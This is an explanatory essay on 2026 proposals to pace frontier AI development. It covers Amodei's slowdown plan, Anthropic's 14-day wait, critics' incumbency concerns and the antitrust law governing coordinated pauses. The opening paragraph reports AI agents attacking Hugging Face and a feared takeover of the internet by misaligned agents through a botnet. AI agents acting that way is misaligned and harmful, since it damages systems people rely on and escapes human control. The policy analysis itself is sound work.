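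Amodei's September essay went further. He wanted to slow the improvement of models soon, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

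Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. Amodei thought one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

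Companies could coordinate in several ways. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a checkpoint for models that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate. Such a model would have to pass specified safety tests before further development or deployment. If the companies agreed to limit access until the model passed, the result could be a restricted rollout. Limits on training compute, or on using AI to improve AI, would delay new models without restricting their release.

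Amodei wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while lawmakers worked on rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November he was putting more emphasis on a law. His proposals then included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

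As a first step, Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. The rule doesn't restrict other internal uses or stop Anthropic from selling the model during that time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer of a 14-day wait very small. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei called the wait a small experimental step. Such a short wait puts Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, which makes it easier to keep while rivals promise nothing similar, but it also gives safety researchers little extra time.

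### Whether restrictions protect incumbents

Smaller developers suspect that the leaders want to protect their own position. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to "consolidate their market position", according to the same newspaper's *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

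Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but he spoke shortly after Amodei asked for both.

A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues this about the tests and thresholds that the leading developers share. It overstates those arrangements by calling them a web of mutual obligation, since no public agreement binds the companies to one another. The point about influence would still apply to any threshold they agreed on.

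Common rules can also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $20 million annual audit, for example, would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. Investors might not fund the smaller company as a result.

Amodei gave critics an argument when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leading developers all slow down together, none falls behind the others, but a startup trying to catch up may face the same limits without their customers or cash.

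The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a related complaint, comparing the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei openly wants to keep China behind and supports restricting its access to chips. The complaint is therefore partly correct for Chinese developers, although Amodei's stated reason is national security, not protecting Anthropic's sales.

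A restricted rollout applies only to the developer's own product. When Anthropic refuses to sell Mythos to most security firms, Cohere and Mistral can offer those firms their own models without Anthropic's permission. The 30-day government review is also voluntary and reportedly covers only closed frontier models, so it places no direct burden on most small companies.

Some critics also think the leaders have proposed too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which would hurt the companies closest to building it. Casar's criticism doesn't refute Gomez's, because a proposal can protect incumbents and still be too weak to protect the public.

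Anthropic's attitude to open-weight models adds to the suspicion. It did not sign a July letter supporting them, as Willison pointed out. Three days later it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban. Its warnings about misuse are reasonable, but open models also compete with Claude on price, and outsiders can't tell how much each concern influences the company.

The charge is weak when a developer restricts its own model and stronger when several developers write rules for everyone. It is also fairly strong when a developer picks partners that compete with companies it has turned away, as Anthropic did with security vendors in Glasswing. Exempting small developers from audits and having an independent body choose partners would solve much of the problem.

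### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, the main obstacle to an agreement between rivals is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits and harms to competition. But they treat some kinds, such as price fixing and simple agreements to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects.

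Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If it did, the court probably wouldn't accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

If the developers of Heron and Egret agreed to keep both models from the public for 30 days, the agreement would be particularly risky because it would withhold finished products from paying customers. It would be safer for them to fund joint research on jailbreaks and choose their launch dates separately. Either company could also decide on its own to wait 30 days.

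Antitrust damages could cancel the benefit of cooperating. Suppose ten million subscribers each lose $2 of value because of the agreed delay, for a total of $20 million. A court can triple the damages in a private antitrust case to $60 million, so each company would pay $30 million if they split it equally. Each would then make $10 million by restricting together, compared with $30 million if both had released.

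Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action on 18 September, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs cite the staff letter and rely heavily on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay.

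The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, so they will have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just express similar opinions. Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support first. Private messages about launch dates would be much stronger evidence.

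The companies disagree about whether they need a legal exemption and how broad it should be. Altman said OpenAI need not wait for one before starting safety work. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow one. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

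These positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different activities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on release timing or the pace of development.

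Companies have had no general guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the existing guidelines. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July. The old guidelines presumed that many collaborations were legal if the participants together had no more than 20 percent of the market. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asked the agencies to restore that presumption. Restoring it would probably do little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose combined share of the market for frontier models is likely much higher. The presumption also covered only agreements that courts judge under the rule of reason.

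Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although private plaintiffs could still sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already had the tools to reassure developers.

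Researchers had expected this problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways developers could pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, and identifies antitrust law as an obstacle. The right-hand columns below apply these four methods to the events of 2026.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low | Anthropic delays its next model |
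| Developers agree to pause under certain conditions | High | None is public |
| One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | High, because the developers still agree to pause | METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither has agreed to pause if the other's model fails |
| A law requires developers to test and pause | Low, because they are obeying the law | Amodei proposes federal legislation |

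A law would also change the incentives for companies that refuse to join voluntary limits, because they would face the same penalty as everyone else. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the United States might do well to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. If a federal law required the developers of Heron and Egret to hold both models back for 30 days, neither developer would lose customers to the other, though both could still lose some to a foreign developer with an equally capable open-weight model.
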